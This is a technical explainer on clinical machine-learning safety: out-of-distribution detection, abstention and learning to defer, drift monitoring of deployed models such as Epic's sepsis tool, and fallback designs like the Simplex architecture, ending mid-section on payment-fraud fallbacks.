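An input is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the training data, such as a child's readings in a model for adults, or a pulse of 80 that someone has typed as 800. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to catch these inputs before anyone uses the prediction. The model's own confidence is an unreliable way to identify them. For example, suppose that in a toy model the log-odds of deterioration are zero at a pulse of 100 and rise by 0.05 with each extra beat per minute. At 120 the risk is 73%. The formula has no check for impossible values, so at 800 it gives log-odds of 35 and a risk that rounds to 100%.

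*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common class of neural networks made of many linear pieces, have the same problem. As an input moves away from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays on a single piece, where the gap between the scores for two classes keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%. A check that uses only the network's output therefore cannot identify these inputs.

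In practice, networks often behave better than this. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that a well-trained network tends to give higher top probabilities to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) built on that observation to create a detector called ODIN. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs become more unusual, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. These experiments are compatible with the proof because they tested less extreme inputs, while the proof covers inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

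The drift would not protect patients at the invented hospital, though. The best guess for a patient nobody has examined is a 5% risk, so an unfamiliar patient would appear safe, with 95% confidence that nothing is wrong.

Examining the inputs directly is safer. COMPOSER does this and outputs "I do not know" if a patient's data are unlike its training data or too unreliable because of missing values or sensor errors. More than three-quarters of its alarms were false in the evaluation by Shashikumar and colleagues before they added the second check, so the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* overstates the benefit when it credits this policy with eliminating false alarms.

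Detectors are also easier to assess on groups than on individual cases. In the breast-cancer study, the model was trained without one tumour subtype and then tested on it. Average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the outcomes, doubled from 0.133 to 0.271. Two groups can differ this much on average and still overlap, so an entropy threshold might let through many of the unfamiliar cases.

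Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested abstention in conditions closer to real use. They trained sepsis models at one emergency department in Palermo and tested them on five other groups of patients, chosen to differ in setting, definition of sepsis or available measurements. The models' chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it fell from 0.91–0.98 at the original site to 0.75–0.95 elsewhere. The researchers report that abstention and related techniques improved performance.

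### Whether language models know when to decline

A language model can decline to answer, or separate software can suppress its answer. Asking the model how sure it is does not help much in deciding which answers to withhold. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models typically state a confidence between 80 and 100, and smaller models do so whether or not their answers are right.

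Training is part of the reason. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than a refusal. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most benchmarks reward such guessing. The obvious correction is to give a refusal a reward c between zero and one, so that answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds c. This is Chow's rule again, with c = 1 − d.

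Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this correction is hard to apply with standard training methods. They tested it on a small network that could either solve a maze or walk to a safe square. With one standard method, a reward of 0.3 or more for the safe square soon made the network go there every time, and a reward of 0.1 made it almost never go. Once a network nearly always does one thing, it rarely tries the alternatives, and the training signal that could change its behaviour fades. Their own method maximises

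(1 − c) log p(success) + c log(1 − p(error))

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, which keeps pressure on the model to attempt the task. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious version of the language model cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that it declined nearly three-quarters of the problems and that about a third of the answers it did give were wrong, so its answers still needed checking.

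Filtering a model's answers with a separate confidence check may work as well as training the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three language models and three sets of factual questions. Training for accuracy alone and then filtering the answers gave error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower, on average, than three methods that train a model to abstain, when the models answered the same share of questions. The abstention-trained model that they examined most closely had improved mainly by answering more accurately, and was hardly better at choosing which answers to withhold. With filtering, a hospital can also adjust the confidence threshold without retraining the model.

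In medical tests, another difficulty is that missing information only sometimes matters. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses scoring rules such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Two or more points mean high risk, and a previous stroke is worth two, so a patient who has had a stroke is at high risk whatever the missing entries are. A patient with one known point and unknown diabetes status cannot be classified. The researchers tested eight models, the newest from late 2025, each only on the rules it could explain correctly. The table shows the share of correct responses for four of the models. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to say when it could not tell.

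| Model | Answer possible, plain prompt | Answer possible, cautious prompt | Answer impossible, plain prompt | Answer impossible, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

For Llama 4 Maverick, the cautious prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. In the researchers' analysis, 82% of mistakes came from filling in a plausible value for a missing item, much as the hospital software in the first section filled in "room air". For a scoring rule, a simple remedy is to have an ordinary program, outside the language model, work out the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow and abstain only if the threshold lies between them.

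Wording and answer options also affect how often models decline. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took medical multiple-choice questions, removed key details from some and added an explicit option to abstain. Adding the option raised the models' uncertainty more than removing details did. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and showing models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step made little difference to how well they abstained.

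Newer models know more, so they need to decline fewer questions, but they are not necessarily better at judging when to decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models on factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting refusals as zero. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered wrongly on only 4% of the questions it did not get right. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, so a low rate does not indicate broad knowledge.

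### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats a referral as having a known cost, but a person who receives a case can also get it wrong. *Learning to defer* estimates both chances of error. If the model is wrong on a case with probability 1 − m, the person with probability h, and the person's time costs t, the system should defer when

1 − m > h + t

Suppose a model is 70% sure about an X-ray and radiologists get such images right 60% of the time. Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would refer the case, because the model's 30% chance of error is above 20%. A rule that compares the model's chance of error with the radiologists' would keep the model's prediction, because 30% is lower than their 40%.

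*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the idea on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers pooled the readings and treated them as coming from one expert. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the unaided expert 91.9%, and the expert with AI help 92.3%. Choosing between the AI and the unaided expert gave 92.0%, no improvement on the AI alone. Adding a third choice, the expert with AI help, raised accuracy to 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of decisions.

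The large gain should be treated with some caution because it comes from the best of many combinations of design and input, tested on a small set of images. That design also did just as well when its only input was which of 14 conditions was in question, with no information about the image. A fixed list of who should judge each condition might therefore provide most of the benefit, at least until the radiologists or the AI change.

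Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people handle. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three deferral methods sent people a disproportionate share of the rarer class. In a set of chest X-rays where only 3.2% of training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 38–48% of collapsed-lung cases, compared with about 10% of all cases. This may be sensible, since the model was trained on few of them.

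The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When half the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, this fell to 62%. Accuracy on the images that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. People may have begun to doubt a long run of identical answers and wrongly switched. In studies of airport screening and mammography, by contrast, people miss whatever is rare. The volunteers were not experts and got no feedback, so the result may not carry over to nurses, but it suggests that a person's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor estimate of h for deferred ones.

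Tiredness also changes h. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Its method varies the expected human accuracy with the number of cases already handled, so a case worth deferring in the morning may not be by evening.

At the invented hospital, referring one patient in ten would mean 100 extra reviews a day, which would take nearly 17 hours of staff time at ten minutes each. If the neighbouring hospital closed and the system correctly recognised the new patients as unfamiliar, referrals could rise several-fold within days, and staff would have to review most of them without the model's help.

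## Detecting that a model has become worse

Withholding doubtful predictions one at a time does not show whether a model has become worse overall. Referrals may rise when a model gets worse, but it can also make more mistakes while staying just as confident. A hospital therefore needs a monitor that examines data from many patients together. The monitor also has to be quick, because each extra day before anybody notices the problem affects 20 more patients at the invented hospital.

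### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most direct method is to compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, plots a measure day by day and signals when it leaves the range that chance would explain. The invented hospital's healthy model catches 40 of 50 deteriorating patients on average. If it catches each one independently with probability 0.8, the standard deviation of the daily number is

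√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8

A common limit is three standard deviations from the average, which here means raising an alarm when the model catches 31 or fewer in a day. The healthy model would trigger the alarm by chance about once in 400 days. The degraded model catches about 20 a day, so it would almost certainly trigger the alarm on the first day.

Smaller declines take longer to find. A model that caught 36 patients a day would cross the limit only about once in 12 days. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, finds such a decline sooner by adding up the daily shortfalls:

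S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + 38 − x(t))

Here x(t) is the number caught on day t, and 38 is halfway between the healthy model's 40 and the weaker model's 36. With the healthy model, the sum tends to fall by 2 a day, so it stays near zero. With the weaker model, it rises by about 2 a day and passes a limit of 12 in about a week.

Hospitals can also track calibration. A model's predicted risks for a day's patients should add up to roughly the number who deteriorate. If a new treatment starts to work, the risks might still add up to 50 when only 35 patients deteriorate. One such day could be chance, because the count varies by about 7 from day to day. Over a week, though, the model would predict 350 cases and the hospital would see 245. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the real example of statin drugs, which made older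 models of heart risk miscalibrated. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes repeating the check after every new outcome. Hospitals still need the other checks, because a calibrated model may fail to identify which patients will deteriorate.

These charts can only be plotted once labels arrive. If the invented hospital needed two weeks to confirm who had deteriorated, the degraded model would miss 280 extra patients before the first point appeared on the chart.

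Some predictions can't be checked for months. Every week, the US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million people on their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with outcomes from 2017 to 2021. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who entered hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,288 false positives. The study found no significant change before the pandemic.

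However, the algorithm had hardly become worse at finding the people at risk. The top tenth contained about 48% of them at both the start and the end. But the share of veterans who had one of the outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Since the top tenth always contains a tenth of all veterans, more of the people in it were false positives. A chart that tracked only the share of correct alarms would have indicated a problem with the model when the main change was in the patients, so it helps to plot the share of cases caught as well.

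Some models decline little in live use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a statistically significant but modest drop in performance when a model that predicts deaths after surgery went live. Part of the drop may be due to differences in the patients, because the original data included outpatients and the live test covered inpatients.

### When good treatment makes a model look bad

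Even after labels arrive, they can make a healthy model look degraded if staff act on its alarms. Suppose the invented hospital's healthy model raises 200 alarms a day, and 40 of those patients would deteriorate without help. If staff prevent 20 of the 40 cases, the record shows only 20 correct alarms out of 200, the same as it would for the degraded model if nobody were treated.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) studies this bias by simulation. When alarms raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and the apparent share of correct alarms by about 65%, although the model had not changed. The paper also reports that an earlier CUSUM method becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more. One remedy is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients, but this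 is hard to justify once staff depend on the model.

Their own remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the model. Let D be deterioration, A an alarm, and E the change that the model causes in the overall rate of deterioration. The corrected share of correct alarms is

P(D | A) − E / P(A)

In the example, the model raises 200 alarms among 1,000 patients, so P(A) = 0.20. Of these alarms, 20 look correct, so P(D | A) = 0.10. The model has also prevented 20 cases among the 1,000 patients, so E = −0.02. The corrected figure is 0.10 + 0.02/0.20 = 0.20, which matches the true proportion of correct alarms, 40 out of 200.

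The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of how effective the treatment is. It also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, which excludes a warning system that recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If the model influences care only through its alarms, a simpler option is to track patients without an alarm. They get the same care as before, so their outcomes are unbiased. The invented hospital could count deteriorations among its 800 unflagged patients and would see the number rise from 10 a day to 30.

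### Watching the inputs instead

Because labels come late, many monitors compare recent inputs with older ones. In a *classifier two-sample test*, an analyst mixes old and new patient records, trains a second model to tell them apart, and tests it on records that were not used in training. If the two groups are alike, the second model should do no better than chance. On 100 old and 100 new records, chance gives about 100 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 7. A score of 120 would be strong evidence that the new records differ from the old ones.

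The test does not show whether a change is harmful. If the invented hospital stopped receiving the unfamiliar patients its model handles badly, the model would catch 42 or 43 patients a day instead of 40, and the test could raise an alarm even though the model's results had improved. With enough records, the test would also detect differences too small to matter.

Tests of this kind can also miss a change that clinicians would consider important. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated live monitoring with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted death within two weeks, and the monitor compared a classifier's outputs on earlier and more recent patients. The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. These changes lowered the model's AUC for patients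 with respiratory disease by 0.12. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives.

But the monitor detected nothing when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues list this change among those that alter what a result means. The monitor also found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. It found one in April 2020 only with a moving 14-day window.

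*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes a way to reduce irrelevant alarms. Software estimates how much each input contributed to each prediction, and the monitor compares these contributions between old and new patients. An input that the model ignores contributes nothing, so a change in it does not affect the comparison. A change in an input that the model uses can still cause an alarm, even if accuracy does not suffer.

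### How D3M uses disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. It relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models mostly agree about familiar patients. If they start to disagree about new ones, the training data did not determine what to predict for such patients, and the model in use may be wrong about them.

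1. *Train.* Developers train a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each patient, this layer gives a probability distribution over the scores for each outcome instead of one fixed set of scores. The main prediction is the outcome with the highest probability after averaging over that distribution.
2. *Calibrate.* Take a batch of m patients from healthy data that the developers did not use for training. Draw random scores from the distributions, turn them into an alternative set of predictions, and calculate how often these differ from the main predictions. Do this 5,000 times and keep the largest disagreement rate. Repeat the whole step for 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 healthy maximums.
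3. *Deploy.* Calculate the largest disagreement rate in the same way for a batch of m new patients. Raise an alarm if it reaches a high quantile of the healthy maximums.

With ȳᵢ for the main prediction for patient i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k-th alternative, the largest disagreement rate in a batch is

φ = maxₖ (number of patients with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ) / m

For a false-alarm rate α, D3M raises an alarm when φ for the new batch is at least the (1 − α) quantile of the healthy values. Suppose m is 200, α is 0.05 and 95% of the healthy values are below 8%. If one of the alternatives differs from the main model on 22 of the 200 new patients, φ is at least 11% and D3M raises an alarm. The hospital can do this without outcomes and without keeping the training data.

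The researchers tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later six-month periods up to 2021. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and every other method detected the drop. D3M's advantage on the hospital data was therefore fewer false alarms. The age shift was also quite easy to detect, since 7.8% of the older group died, compared with 0.8% of the younger one.

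D3M was less reliable with small batches. The table shows how often three methods detected a known loss of accuracy in a public set of heart-disease records. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and has to train models during use.

| Patients in batch | D3M | Detectron | Classifier two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% | 51% |
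| 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |

D3M's detection rate rose to 93% with 100 patients and 99% with 200. These figures are somewhat favourable because Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on healthy data was below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the loss of accuracy, which a hospital could not do before its model first failed.

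The mathematical guarantees cover an idealised version of D3M for two possible outcomes and assume no concept shift. Even then, D3M can fail however many patients it examines. If the alternatives can disagree with the main model as much on healthy data as on new patients, D3M detects real deterioration about as rarely as it raises false alarms. A more accurate main model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives can match its accuracy while disagreeing with it.

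### What no monitor can detect without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without labels. A simple one uses the model's predicted risks. If the risks of the 200 flagged patients add up to 40 and those of all 1,000 patients add up to 50, the model should be catching 40/50 = 80% of cases. If the flagged patients' risks later add up to only 20 while the total is still 50, the estimate drops to 40%. This works only while the risks remain calibrated, and calibration is one of the things the hospital wants to check. Other methods calculate an upper limit on the new error rate from the old error rate and the most that a rival model can disagree with the original. Nguyen and colleagues object that these methods assume errors have increased, so they also raise alarms for harmless shifts.

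No monitor of this kind can detect every failure, and the proof is short. Let the monitor be any rule that decides whether to raise an alarm from the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the model's outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Compare a healthy hospital with one where concept shift alone has made the model worse. The inputs then follow the same distribution in both hospitals. The outputs do too, because the model calculates them from the inputs. Everything that reaches the monitor has the same distribution in both cases, so

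P(alarm | degraded) = P(alarm | healthy)

A monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of healthy days will also raise an alarm on 5% of degraded days, so it could do equally well by ignoring the data and raising alarms at random. Data from more patients or a more sophisticated method would not help.

The invented hospital's failure could happen this way. Suppose that a new treatment protects 20 of the 40 flagged patients who used to deteriorate. In the same month, an infection that does not affect the recorded readings causes 20 more unflagged patients to deteriorate. The readings and scores look the same as before, but the model now catches only 20 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, instead of 40.

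A few labels are enough to tell the two cases apart. Suppose staff look up 20 patients who deteriorated and count how many the model had flagged. The healthy model should have flagged about 16 and the degraded one about 8. If the hospital treats 12 or fewer as a sign of trouble, it will wrongly suspect the healthy model 3% of the time and detect the degraded one 98% of the time. Reports from nurses are valuable for the same reason, because they describe how patients are doing, which the monitor doesn't measure.

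### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor will usually be wrong when it sounds, because failures are rare. Suppose that the model is degraded on 2% of days, and that the monitor sounds on 90% of degraded days and 5% of healthy ones. In 1,000 days there are 20 degraded days, which produce 18 correct alarms, and 980 healthy days, which produce 49 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

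18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the rate used in D3M's tests on public data, the figure would be about 16%. With a rate of 1%, it would be 65%, but a monitor that strict would probably miss more failures. A hospital that monitored 20 healthy models with a rate of 5% would average one false alarm a day.

Waiting for a second alarm the next day may not confirm the first, because the two days are often not independent. Two consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days, so the second alarm may only repeat the first. If the days were independent, 87% of such double alarms would be correct. If the alarm is real, waiting also affects another 20 patients at the invented hospital.

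Checking labels after an alarm is a better test because it provides new information. If staff looked up 20 deteriorated patients after each of the 67 alarms, they would confirm about 17.6 of the 18 real ones and wrongly confirm about 1.6 of the 49 false ones. About 92% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The monitor can therefore have a fairly high false-alarm rate if the check is quick and the hospital has enough recent outcomes.

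### Sepsis warnings in US hospitals

Hospitals' early sepsis warnings used simple rules based on signs such as temperature and pulse. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), a larger share than the degraded model at the invented hospital misses.

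Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing records and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was of little clinical use.

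A drift monitor would not have helped here, because it compares a model with its own past. A hospital that used the first months as its baseline would have recorded a weak model as normal. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals first run a new model without showing its output to clinicians, and measure how well it works on their own patients.

The timing of the predictions matters as much as the definition, because the model often flagged patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at Michigan. At the hospital's alert threshold, the first version of the model flagged 79% of sepsis patients if every prediction up to discharge was counted, 38% if only predictions before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and 20% if only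 those before the first sign that clinicians were already acting were counted. With that last cutoff, its AUC was 0.47. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives higher percentages, but those measure how well the model ranks patients, not the share it identifies. A monitor that included late predictions would have reported good performance from a model that gave clinicians almost no advance warning.

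The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patient population. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. If so, the nurses had noticed a case of concept shift.

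Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, confirm that the number of alerts rose. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but the study did not measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

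A chart of alerts per patient would have shown the change sooner than a chart of all alerts. One week after the first case, 11% of patients had an alert, up from 9–10%, but the total number of alerts was still normal because there were fewer patients. After two weeks, the share was 15%.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. On predictions made before clinicians acted, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis.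 The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold.

These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a clinician to order both. This would make the model look more accurate, whereas in the simulations by Ansari and colleagues successful treatment made a model look worse. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the alerts had only a small effect on the results. The evaluation also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

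According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

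## What takes over when the model is withdrawn

When a monitor sounds an alarm, the hypothetical hospital can keep the model running or fall back to the bedside rule. If it withdraws a model that still works well or keeps one that has degraded, it catches ten fewer cases a day than it would have with the other choice.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design for this problem, the *Simplex architecture*, which they first used to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. It combines a high-performance component that nobody can guarantee, a simple component that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them.

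Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two examples. The first balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network, trained in simulation, normally keeps the rod upright. The trusted component is a formula that multiplies the rod's and arm's deviations from balance by fixed numbers. The researchers estimated the range of positions and speeds from which this formula can bring the rod back. If x holds the two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix from that estimate, the instability index is

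I = xᵀPx

The index is 0 at perfect balance and stays below 1 wherever the formula should be able to recover. The monitor calculates it every 2 milliseconds. If the index reaches 1, the formula takes over, and the network regains control only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

In one run the researchers gave the rod a hard push. The network drove it towards falling, the monitor switched to the formula, and the network resumed once the rod was steady. One known weakness of the design is that a single bad command could carry the rod beyond recovery between two checks. This never happened in the tests, probably because the estimated range was cautious. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery-robot controller that avoids this weakness by predicting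 where the network's next command would take the robot and switching beforehand if that position is unsafe.

The second example by Nesti and colleagues is a rover that drives along a corridor and measures distances with a laser scanner. Its monitor uses three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

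When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond measurement cycle. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover still finished the course because the zones slowed it near walls. The paper plots single runs, so these results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails.

### What does not carry over to advice

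The pendulum's monitor takes 500 measurements a second of what it protects, but data on which patients deteriorated reach the hospital's monitor only later. The two fallbacks also differ in reliability. The formula should always steady the rod within the estimated range, while the bedside rule misses 20 of 50 patients even when it works as intended.

A safe state is also harder to define for a warning system than for a robot. A rover that stands still in a corridor is unlikely to hurt anyone, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots, points out that a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may do harm by stopping. When a warning system stops, its alarms stop too, and nurses who are used to them may take a quiet screen as a sign that their patients are well. If the nurses have cut back their own checks since the model arrived,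 switching it off with no replacement could leave patients worse off than before the hospital bought it.

The rover's speed limits suggest an option between full use of the model and withdrawal. Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, also recommends several operating modes, including fixed rules when uncertainty rises and human supervision for sensitive decisions. The invented hospital could keep using the model for the kind of patient that filled its training data, where it catches 85% of deteriorating cases, and use the bedside rule for everyone else. The table shows how many of the 50 deteriorating patients each arrangement would catch, assuming that the rule catches 60% of both kinds and that software sorts the patients correctly.

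| Arrangement | Ordinary day | After the neighbouring hospital closes |
|---|---|---|
| Model for everyone | 40 | 20 |
| Rule for everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Model for familiar patients, rule for the rest | 41 | 31 |

The mixed arrangement does best in both columns, and it works without anyone noticing that the mix of patients has changed. Real software would sort some patients wrongly, which would reduce the advantage. The arrangement also does not protect against concept shift, where the model becomes worse for familiar patients too.

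### When to switch

Let p be the probability that the model is degraded, given everything the staff know. If they keep it running, they can expect it to catch

40(1 − p) + 20p = 40 − 20p

patients a day. The rule catches 30 whether or not the model is degraded. Switching is therefore better when 30 > 40 − 20p, which means when p > 0.5. If the hospital had a better rule that caught 35, the condition would be 35 > 40 − 20p, or p > 0.25. In general, if the healthy model catches H patients, the degraded model G and the rule R, with R between G and H, staff should switch when

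p > (H − R) / (H − G)

A better fallback lowers the threshold because a mistaken switch does less harm and a correct one helps more. Alarms from the monitor in the previous section were correct about 27% of the time, which is between the two thresholds, so an alarm would justify switching to the rule that catches 35 but not to the one that catches 30.

Over 1,000 days, that monitor gives 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. With the weaker rule, switching for one day after each alarm catches 18 × 10 = 180 more patients after correct alarms and 49 × 10 = 490 fewer after false ones. The table compares this policy with one in which staff first look up 20 recent outcomes and switch only if these confirm the alarm. The figures are extra patients caught over the 1,000 days, compared with never switching, and assume that the check takes no time.

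| Policy | Rule catches 30 | Rule catches 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after every alarm | −310 | +25 |
| Switch after a confirmed alarm | about +160 | about +256 |

The threshold also depends on how bad the degraded model is. If it still caught 28 patients a day, staff would need to be 83% sure the model had degraded before they switched to the weaker rule. Staff seldom know how many patients the degraded model is catching when the alarm sounds, so a hospital might prepare one threshold for a mild failure and another for a severe one. A hospital that had promised a minimum level of service might also switch earlier than the formula implies, because the average can be acceptable even when there is a small chance of a very bad day.

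### Hysteresis

A single threshold can make a system switch back and forth. Suppose the estimated probability of degradation on six successive days is 0.45, 0.55, 0.48, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, the hospital would change methods five times, and nurses arriving for a shift might not know which one was in use.

*Hysteresis* prevents this by using one threshold for leaving the main model and a stricter one for returning, such as the pendulum's values of 1 and 0.1. If the hospital switched to the rule when the estimated probability rose above 0.5 and returned to the model only when it fell below 0.2, it would change methods once in the six days. On the third and fifth days, the model would be expected to catch 30.4 and 30.6 patients, compared with 30 for the rule, so staying on the rule would miss about one more patient in total. A wide gap between the thresholds does more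 harm if the estimate settles inside it. At a probability of 0.25, the model should catch 35 patients, so the hospital would miss five more for every day it stayed on the rule.

Another way to prevent rapid switching is to set a *dwell time*, the minimum time the system must stay on the fallback before it can switch back. Jäger and colleagues use one because switching too quickly between two controllers can make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

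An outage on March 25, 2026 illustrates the value of waiting before returning to a model. Anthropic announced a fix at 15:37 UTC, was investigating again at 16:58, and reported at 19:53 that the errors had come back, according to status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The incident lasted just over nine hours. A customer who returned to the model at the first announcement might have had to leave it again within 81 minutes, while one who waited for two hours without errors would have stayed on the backup. However, a quiet period does not prove that a repair has worked, and a hospital would need further evidence before it trusted a degraded model again.

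### Layered fallbacks for payment fraud

A payment company has a fraction of a second to decide whether a payment is fraudulent, so nobody can work out a rule by hand. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe the fallbacks at Trustly, which processes payments from bank accounts in North America. Its fraud models rely on data from customers' banks, and any of these banks can have an outage. The design covers four types of failure:

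1. Data are missing because a bank's service is down.
2. Data arrive but are corrupted.
3. The model does not answer.
4. The model answers too slowly.

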